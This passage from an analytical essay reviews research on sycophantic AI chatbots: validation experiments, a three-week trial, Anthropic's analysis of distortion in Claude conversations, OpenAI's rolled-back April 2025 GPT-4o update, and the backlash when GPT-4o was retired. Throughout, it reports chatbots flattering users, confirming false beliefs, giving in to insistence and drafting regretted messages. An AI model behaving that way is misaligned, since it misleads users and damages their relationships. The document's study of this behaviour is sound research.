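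The second collection consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong, which set the human endorsement rate at 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third collection contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models' endorsement rates ranged from 22% to 71%. Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations of models.

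### One conversation about a conflict

In the first of three experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the same forum. In one, a woman and her 16-year-old daughter are staying with the woman's sister, who texts the girl asking her to make dinner and gets angry when the girl refuses. The woman calls her sister delusional and later phones her, but her sister doesn't pick up.

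Participants read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. They wrote a message to the other person, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The second experiment, with 801 people, used similar materials, but some participants were told that a person had written the reply.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as the opposite. They told both versions to be polite and empathetic. Without these instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each endorsed users' actions in the same conversations about as often as the validating version did.

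The table shows the estimated effect of a validating reply compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

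For real conflicts, participants' belief that they were right was about 25% higher after validation, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower. These effects were at most half as large as in the first experiment, perhaps because people already have settled views about their own quarrels. In the live chat, participants also trusted the validating chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. In the messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a validating one.

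A warm, casual style made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The verdict changed their judgement whether or not the tone was friendly, which supports the distinction between comfort and endorsement. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

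Some participants seem to have mistaken agreement for impartiality. In written comments on the live chat, 7% of those who used the validating chatbot and 8% of those who used the critical one described their chatbot as objective or unbiased. In the second experiment, validation had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. A user who approves of a validating reply because she thinks it is a neutral opinion is mistaken about what she received. If she withdrew her approval after learning that the chatbot takes everyone's side, that would suggest she is one principal who had bad information.

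Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this. After participants in the live-chat experiment had given their ratings, the researchers told them all whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them, and that its stance was not a real judgement of their behaviour. They did not ask for a second rating, which would have shown how much of the participants' approval depended on thinking that the chatbot had weighed both sides.

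### What the comparison leaves open

The critical chatbot was no more impartial than the validating one, because it was told to treat the user as wrong whatever had happened. A one-point gap in how right people felt could therefore mean that validation raised their confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as implicit agreement.

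It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Someone who is less willing to apologise may be avoiding her responsibility, or she may have stopped blaming herself for something that was not her fault. The forum had at least reached a verdict on the imagined conflicts, though it came from strangers who had read only one side of the story.

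### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

The second project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a validating chatbot with a neutral one. Lujain Ibrahim led it, with Cheng and Lee among her co-authors, and its five studies included 3,075 people. The validating chatbot agreed with users and supported their reasoning. To make the neutral one, the team had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove validating language.

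In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They rated emotional support (understanding and care) as more important from a close person than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The gap was 0.64 for recognition of their strengths and 0.29 for certainty about what to do next. There was no detectable difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

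In the second study, 391 other people discussed a situation with either the validating or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the validating one gave higher ratings for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognition (by 0.73), but not for practical advice. So the validating chatbot did better on the kinds of support that people mainly look for from friends and family.

The two studies don't establish a conflict between what people say they want from AI and what they enjoy once they have it. Different people took part in each, and those in the first were asked only how much each kind of support mattered. Someone can look mainly to her friends for comfort and still be glad to get it from a chatbot.

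In a third study, 592 people reported what they expected from a conversation about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had just used the validating chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). The study measured only expectations, so it did not show whether they later had fewer or worse conversations with people close to them.

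In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a validating, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The topics mostly involved questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm.

Participants with the validating chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, people came to enjoy warm chatbots less. Being understood may keep its appeal longer than a chatbot's jokes and personal questions do, but the two trials differed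 in their chatbots and questions.

The benefits did not extend beyond the conversations. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the validating chatbot did not feel more understood by other people, show more intellectual humility, or have a better general mood. They became almost as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends or family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

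That drop is about 0.2 of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the validating chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on its exact size.

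The researchers attribute the drop to participants comparing the chatbot with other people. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by others than by the chatbot, while in the validating group the gap was only 0.13. Participants with a narrower gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives, and this accounted for about 41% of the difference between the groups. However, the researchers controlled only which chatbot people used, so something else could have affected both how understood they felt and how satisfied they were.

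After three weeks of personal advice, participants with the validating chatbot did not rate themselves detectably higher than those in the neutral group when comparing themselves with the average person. They tended slightly to rate themselves above the particular people in their lives, but this could easily be due to chance. This possible harm had appeared in earlier experiments on political topics, which PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes. In those experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves.

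### Does validation make people blame others?

Another possible explanation for the lower social satisfaction was that discussing conflicts with a validating chatbot made people think worse of the others involved. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the validating chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no less able or willing to consider that person's point of view.

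This seems hard to reconcile with the first project, in which one validating conversation made people more certain that they were right. In the live chats, the effect works out at about 0.6 of a standard deviation for belief in being right and about 0.26 for willingness to repair. A study of 1,099 people divided into two equal groups would probably detect either, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the effects were really of similar size.

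The different comparisons may explain much of the disagreement. If most of the gap in the live chats came from critical replies making people doubt themselves, comparing validation with neutral replies would show little effect. The woman would then leave a validating conversation with roughly the same opinion of her sister, but would have missed being challenged. But if people hear neutral replies as agreement, as Cheng and colleagues found, both of Ibrahim's groups may have received some validation, which would hide part of its effect. Removing the affirming phrases would not fully solve this, because helping someone word an angry message implies that sending it is reasonable.

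The two projects also measured different things. A person can become surer that she acted well without blaming anyone else more, for instance by deciding that the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The first project found that validating chatbots brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of their messages, but users may have thought about the other person anyway.

A single experiment could settle most of this if it compared validating, neutral and critical chatbots and measured belief in being right, blame and willingness to repair. The researchers should also ask people before the conversation how right they think they are, to see which chatbots changed that belief.

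### Harm and the user's own later verdict

None of these results shows that participants changed their minds about a reply, because no one asked them to judge it a second time. The studies measured harms, or what the researchers took to be harms. Whether a reply harms someone is a separate question from whether she later disapproves of it, though the answer to one can be evidence about the other.

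Suppose the woman follows the midnight reply, never apologises and slowly loses touch with her sister. A year later she still thinks she was right and is glad the chatbot told her so. If she is calm and well informed when she makes that judgement, the reply also served her reflective interest. Many people would say the reply damaged an important relationship, but to object on her behalf, they would need a standard of what is good for her that doesn't depend on her own judgement.

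The reverse can happen too. She might apologise the next morning despite the reply, make up with her sister and still regret the conversation when she rereads it, because she doesn't want to be someone who needs flattery. The reply did no lasting damage, but it catered to a desire she would rather not have. None of the scales in either project would have measured that regret.

Some of the measured harm also falls on other people. When someone refuses to apologise, the person owed the apology may bear most of the harm. That is a good reason for a chatbot to care about the sister, but it doesn't show that the user's own wishes conflict. The fall in willingness to repair would count as a harm to the user only if she wanted the relationship mended, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much participants wanted that.

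The fall in social satisfaction is closer to a harm by the user's own standards, because participants reported it about their own lives. But their answers were about their friends and families, not the chatbot. A participant who answered 5 instead of 6 could not know what she would have answered after three weeks with the neutral version, so she had no particular reason to hold the chatbot responsible. Researchers could tell such participants about the average effect and ask whether they would still choose the same chatbot. Those who changed their minds would be revising their forecast of how the chatbot would affect them. Others might reasonably decide that feeling understood several times a week is worth losing a fifth of a point of satisfaction.

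The effect on certainty makes a user's later verdict harder to interpret. If validation leaves someone more convinced that she was right, and the conviction lasts, she will have more reason to approve of the validation when researchers ask her later. The same problem affects rules that rely on the user's final endorsement, and the live-chat experiment suggests that a single conversation may be enough to create it. A critical chatbot could benefit in the same way, since someone it has persuaded that she was in the wrong may be grateful to it.

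### A choice after three short conversations

In Cheng's experiments, each participant used only one version of the chatbot, so none of them could choose between validation and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice in their fifth study. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it with a validating, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, for three turns each. The chatbots had no labels and appeared in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% of participants picked the validating chatbot as the one they would most want to continue talking to.

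People who chose the validating chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often cited its objectivity. The two groups may therefore have agreed about what each chatbot was like but wanted different things from the conversation.

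The choice is better evidence of preference than a single rating because participants had tried the alternatives. But it still reflects momentary approval, because they chose minutes after first using the chatbots, before acting on any advice, and were asked which conversation they wanted to continue. Someone could want to keep talking to the chatbot that understood her while thinking that another had given her the reply she needed. Participants might have chosen differently if asked which reply they would want to have followed when they looked back a month later.

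The majority was also small. Of the 500 people, 273 chose validation, and the margin of error runs from about 50% to 59%. If 24 of those 273 had changed their minds a week later and no one had moved the other way, validation would have lost its majority, though it would still have been the most popular of the three.

We can work out from the reported test statistic that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging versions, but not which version was ahead. Either way, at least a fifth of all participants preferred a chatbot that took no side, and at least a fifth preferred one that questioned them. Even without considering what users might think later, a developer who gave everyone the most popular version would be denying nearly half of these users their immediate choice.

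If 55 people in 100 want validation and 45 don't, the simplest explanation is that people differ, and each of them may be consistent. This split is therefore not evidence that each user is two principals. A preference model trained on their pooled choices could still learn to favour validation, and the 45 would then get replies that they disliked both at the time and on reflection. Their complaint would be that the developer had listened to other people, not that it had put their momentary approval ahead of their reflective interest.

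Choosing the neutral or challenging chatbot also doesn't show that someone is free of inner conflict. Participants were in a paid online study, and many were probably calmer than the woman was after her quarrel. Some who wanted an honest opinion during the study might ask for reassurance at midnight. Others might choose the challenging chatbot because they admire toughness, and later wish they had let themselves be comforted. We can't tell from the study how common either change would be.

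## Records from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots hold records of people asking about their own lives, sometimes during a crisis, without a researcher paying them to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Who's in Charge?*, a study Anthropic published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often a chatbot might lead people away from the facts or from their own values.

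### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study distinguishes three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, a user comes to believe something false, for instance that her partner is manipulating her, because the chatbot agreed with her suspicion. In value judgement distortion, she judges what is right or important in a way that doesn't reflect her own values. In action distortion, she does something that conflicts with her values, such as sending a harsh message that the chatbot wrote for her. Sharma and colleagues define values as principles that guide someone across many situations. Their standard is therefore close to reflective interest, except that they had to infer the user's values from a transcript.

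Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has this potential if the chatbot confirms a doubtful belief or the user hands it a moral judgement or a personal decision. The researchers compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which is harmless as long as the doctor does what the patient considers best for her. They counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having followed the chatbot's advice.

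Claude Opus 4.5 graded each relevant conversation's potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from model-written summaries of similar conversations.

Severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and mild cases of each kind appeared in about one in 50 to 70. A severe case involves a user who systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, while a mild one involves a user who only occasionally asks for its opinion on moral questions. The woman who asked about her sister at midnight would probably not have counted as severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

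Many of these conversations resembled hers. False beliefs most often arose through sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users who left moral judgements to Claude typically asked whether they were wrong, got a confident verdict on a partner or relative, and rarely disputed it. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stressed that users actively sought these replies and that Claude provided them.

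### Ratings and regret

To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table combines frequencies from the December sample with ratings from this one.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Ratings with moderate or severe potential | Ratings with signs of actual distortion |
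|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Well below average |

The researchers found actual distortion of value judgements only among the rated conversations, perhaps because people tend to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly.

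Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them, often to partners or relatives, came back upset. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had accepted and sent the drafts, so their regret is evidence of a reversal, though it is less clear what kind. Someone who regretted her message after the other person blocked her may simply have predicted the outcome wrongly. Someone who regretted it as soon as she had sent it had learned nothing new about the outcome, so a passing impulse fits her case better. A user who felt she had ignored her intuition apparently had doubts from the start. But the phrases in the summaries are illustrative, not exact quotations, so we can't use them to determine which explanation applies to an individual user.

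People who had adopted false beliefs mostly did not express regret. Some believed in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still held the beliefs, and such conversations got better ratings than average. Nobody had shown these users that they were wrong, so they lacked the information that made the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study change their minds. They may have continued to approve of the conversations only because they still held the false beliefs.

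This contrast is partly built into the definitions. The researchers used regret as one sign of a distorted action, so that group was bound to contain many dissatisfied users. Signs of a distorted belief included statements like "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from pleased users. We therefore can't conclude from the ratings that distorted actions are generally more regrettable than distorted beliefs.

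Regret expressed in a log can show that a user changed her mind, but its absence is weak evidence that she endorses what happened. Suppose 100 people send a message that a chatbot wrote, and 30 later regret it. If only one in ten of those 30 returns to the same conversation to say so, the log will contain three expressions of regret. Of the 97 people who said nothing, 70 (about 72%) have no regrets, compared with 70% of the whole group. The researchers could look for regret only within a single conversation, and they describe their counts of actual distortion as a probable lower bound.

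The high ratings for conversations with potential distortion also have several possible explanations. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from the rest. The researchers did not know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who asked for help with a breakup might have given a thumbs-up to any sympathetic reply, including one that challenged her.

Timing may also partly explain why conversations with distortion potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up. The monthly share rose from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to more than 83% by the following autumn, and distortion potential also became more common over the period. If these conversations were twice as common in the second half of the period as in the first, their share would have been about a percentage point above the overall average even if users liked them no better than other conversations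 from the same month.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but that they may instead reflect a robust desire to defer. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. A user exhausted by small decisions might be glad, then and later, that a chatbot made a few for her, and there would be no conflict for a second principal to explain. But she might also wish she were less inclined to defer, in which case her rating would reflect a desire she doesn't endorse, and researchers would have to ask her to find out which is true.

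### Whether a preference model rewards such replies

Training a chatbot on these ratings might teach it to distort users' judgement more often. To test whether a preference model would encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model told to validate and direct the user.

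Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and a preference model picked the highest-scoring reply from a random selection of them. The larger the selection, the more the result depends on the preference model's scoring. The share of distorting replies among those picked hardly changed as the selection grew towards 32. It would have risen if the preference model tended to score distorting replies above the others, and fallen if it tended to score them below.

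Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result does not show what a model trained only on thumbs-up ratings would do. It does suggest that a company can keep its training from simply copying the pattern in raw user feedback. But the preference model did not discourage distorting replies either, so further training with it would probably not have removed them.

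The published examples raise doubts about the label. In one, a user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grader classified the first reply as supporting distortion and the second as avoiding it. The preference model scored them 0.838 and −0.139. If its scores follow the usual formula, the first reply would win about 73% of the time.

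A hungry, distracted person might well prefer the first reply on reflection too. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A reply can therefore count as distorting without going against what the user would want after thinking it over.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months into the period that Sharma and colleagues studied, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using training that directly rewarded thumbs-up ratings. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

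In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model it had withdrawn not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model handled memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

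A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a 20% weight in the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply does, by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking flips at one third, even though neither the replies nor users' ratings of them have changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

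OpenAI's two accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, on 2 May, it listed thumbs-up data as one of several causes and said only that the data had "likely" amplified the shift. Both accounts are explanations after the event, and neither reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal.

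In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on standard sets of questions, but none of these measured sycophancy for the purpose of approving a release. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Such trials track ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so they recorded the kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded. The only warning came from expert testers who had talked with the model at length, some of whom thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI discussed whether to hold the update back, but released it because of the positive signals from users.

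The company then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and explain even small updates publicly. It promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction would matter to a user who changes her mind, while a choice of personalities would help users who disagree with one another.

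The rollback followed approval in the trial and rejection within days, but OpenAI didn't report that the same people had changed their minds. The users in the trial may have continued to like the model while others, seeing it for the first time, disliked it. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a small percentage of unhappy users would have been a very large number of people. When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether, some users protested.

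### Sycophancy in current models

The problem persisted after GPT-4o. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in September 2026. Another model played a user who kept pressing for a favourable answer over five messages, and a third model judged the transcripts. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered the user too much in 26.2% of conversations, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64.4%, the highest. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 27.4%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so models presumably fail less often in ordinary use.

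In 94% of the failures that the judge cited, the problem came after the first reply. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence. The chatbot's first answer was better, so misunderstanding the facts of her situation can't fully explain the change. The transcripts alone aren't enough to tell whether the chatbot treated her insistence as a sign of what she really wanted or training had taught it to yield.

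An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 7.4%, but in scenarios designed to test emotional support, the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A more careful instruction that also asked for proportionate warmth lowered the sycophancy rate to 24.9% without making Gemini colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned this instruction on their own test, so it might work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce endorsement without removing comfort.

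Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is declining. Anthropic reports that rates have fallen from one generation of its models to the next. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no significant trend across the industry since 2024. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Results also depend on the test. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on one well-known benchmark and the least on another. The first measured whether models gave up correct answers under pressure, and the second whether they validated users in personal matters.

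Recent evidence also suggests that users' ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small families of open models. Before any training on preferences, developers usually train a model to imitate example replies. On a test of social sycophancy, the models scored between 41% and 53% before this stage and between 75% and 84% after it. Across the study's three tests, the later preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

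On this evidence, a developer could make a chatbot flattering by training it to imitate the wrong examples, without asking any user to rate it. That would weaken the case for blaming either of the woman's two verdicts. But none of the three models was trained with a reward signal based on millions of users' thumbs-up ratings, as the April update was. Approval can also influence a model through the examples it imitates. OpenAI takes some of its example replies from existing models, and if those models had learned to please raters, new ones could learn to do the same by imitating them.

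### The user's conflict and the company's interest

A company can profit from approval whether or not its users are in conflict with themselves. The log will contain a thumbs-up and another visit the next evening whether the woman likes the midnight reply, regrets it but has nobody else to talk to, or still believes something false that the chatbot told her. In all three cases the company gains a satisfied and active user.

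Even a company that cares only about users' approval may not benefit from making its chatbot ever more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some of them after talking to a chatbot. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that last difference could be due to chance. Naveed and Fain also found that an extremely agreeable chatbot earned no better ratings than the ordinary one.

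Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have calibrated their models to the level of sycophancy users like best. This would explain why sycophancy has stayed roughly level, and why both more accurate and more flattering versions can fail to please users. But it wouldn't show that this level is good for users, or that they would endorse it later. Users may also prefer less sycophancy in financial decisions than in a quarrel. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered participants a choice of chatbots after conversations about personal situations, a small majority picked the validating one.

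Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that distortion attracts users. For each topic, they compared its monthly share of rated interactions with how often those interactions had distortion potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations aren't strong evidence, because they cover only about 14 months, during which distortion potential was rising and people were rating more conversations about personal matters and fewer about software. Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. The figures also count rated interactions, so they don't show whether anyone came back because of a distorting reply.

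The April update is better evidence about a company's choices, because OpenAI had to decide between two conflicting signals and trusted users' approval over testers' unease. But the choice doesn't show the company's motive. OpenAI may have sincerely taken approval as the best available guide to what was good for users, or it may have wanted the popularity. The rollback doesn't settle the question, since a company that cared only about its reputation would also have withdrawn an embarrassing model.

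A company could separate the two influences by extending the trials it already runs. A month after users tried either a more validating or a more candid version, it could ask them to judge particular replies they had received. If many now rejected validating replies they had first liked, and the company released the validating version anyway because people used it more, its own interest would better explain what followed.

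Outside researchers can't run such a trial. Anthropic acknowledges that they have to rely on analyses that companies choose to publish, or on public collections of conversations that may not represent normal use. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations, using the same privacy-preserving tool as Sharma and colleagues. This gives the institutions some independence in choosing what to study, but the tool only analyses past conversations, so they can't use it to find out what the users think now.

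## Users who ask for validation and users who forbid it in advance

Conversation logs seldom show why a user wanted a particular reply, but users who enjoy validation can often explain why they do, and some recognize the sycophancy. In June 2026, TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* described interviews with several such users under changed names. Claire finds ChatGPT sycophantic "to the point of being untrustworthy" but enjoys its praise while rolling her eyes. Luca, who felt undervalued at work, knew that the chatbot was only repeating his own view and still found it therapeutic. Maddy complained to the chatbot about a breakup because she couldn't say much to friends she shared with her ex and didn't want her own friends to think her whiny.

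Unlike some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Claire and Luca did not mistake agreement for impartiality.

Everyone TechRadar spoke to who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period said that the validation eventually began to feel hollow. Abbey had been glad to hear that her manager was behaving badly. Then she pasted in a conversation, the chatbot took the manager's side by mistake, and she realised she had been wrong about the chatbot, which would have backed her however she behaved. Luca grew suspicious of the flattery without any such discovery and turned down the personality settings, but he still calls the chatbot a "decent enough proxy" for human validation. He may have needed encouragement in the bad months and not afterwards, in which case his earlier and later verdicts don't conflict.

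### Reasons for wanting validation

Larger studies give similar reasons. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words connected with flattery and agreement. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users from the second half of 2025. They estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and 9.46% was negative. They counted words from fixed lists, so the figures are rough and the gap between them means little.

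Many who welcomed validation were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had nobody supportive around them. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Critics worried that it would encourage people to cut off friends who were trying to help.

*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, also describes a lack of support elsewhere. One transgender participant would turn to a chatbot because finding affirmation elsewhere was slow and disheartening, and sometimes meant facing transphobia within the LGBTQ community. Another participant warned that a chatbot would never question a user's own behaviour. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots in a mental health crisis, one respondent was not out to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area. *Emotional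 Support with Conversational AI* (2026) adds that users want "consequence-free support", meaning the chance to talk without burdening anyone or risking rejection.

These users often compare the chatbot with silence or hostility, not with a candid friend. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister has already heard from her mother, aunt and husband that she was wrong, one voice on her side might help her think. But isolation is a better reason to comfort a user than to agree with her. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone with no other adviser that she is blameless, she has nobody to correct the mistake, so it may harm her more than it would harm a person with many friends.

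### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

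OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it. In a notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that newer models now offered controls for warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had restored the model for paying users, so 0.1% of all users could be a much larger share of those able to choose it.

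In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who claims to know what the child wants. Demands for rights were nearly twice as common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice as in other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but any difference in expressions of grief was within the margin of error.

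Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. Both samples over-represent the most committed users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

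Neither study shows how many protesters wanted a chatbot that always agreed with them. Wu had no category for this, and a user who missed being agreed with might have praised the model's empathy or style instead. The switch to GPT-5 also changed several things at once. The new model had a different manner, was less sycophantic according to OpenAI, and was unfamiliar to users. The protesters also weren't asking for the unusually flattering version of April 2025, which OpenAI had already rolled back.

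The clearest report that some users want uncritical support comes second-hand from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Windows Central reported that he thought it was good that ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man", but found it sad to hear users ask for the old behaviour because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. These users might still have wanted encouragement rather than constant agreement, since a parent can tell a child she is doing a good job without agreeing with everything she says.

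Warmth, attachment and agreement can occur separately. Jade, another of TechRadar's interviewees, sent a chatbot a photograph of the night sky and enjoyed its enthusiasm as it told her what she was looking at, though she had expressed no opinion for it to agree with. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, measures excitement separately from uncritical agreement. The user who missed Rui might reject a new model that behaved exactly as Rui did.

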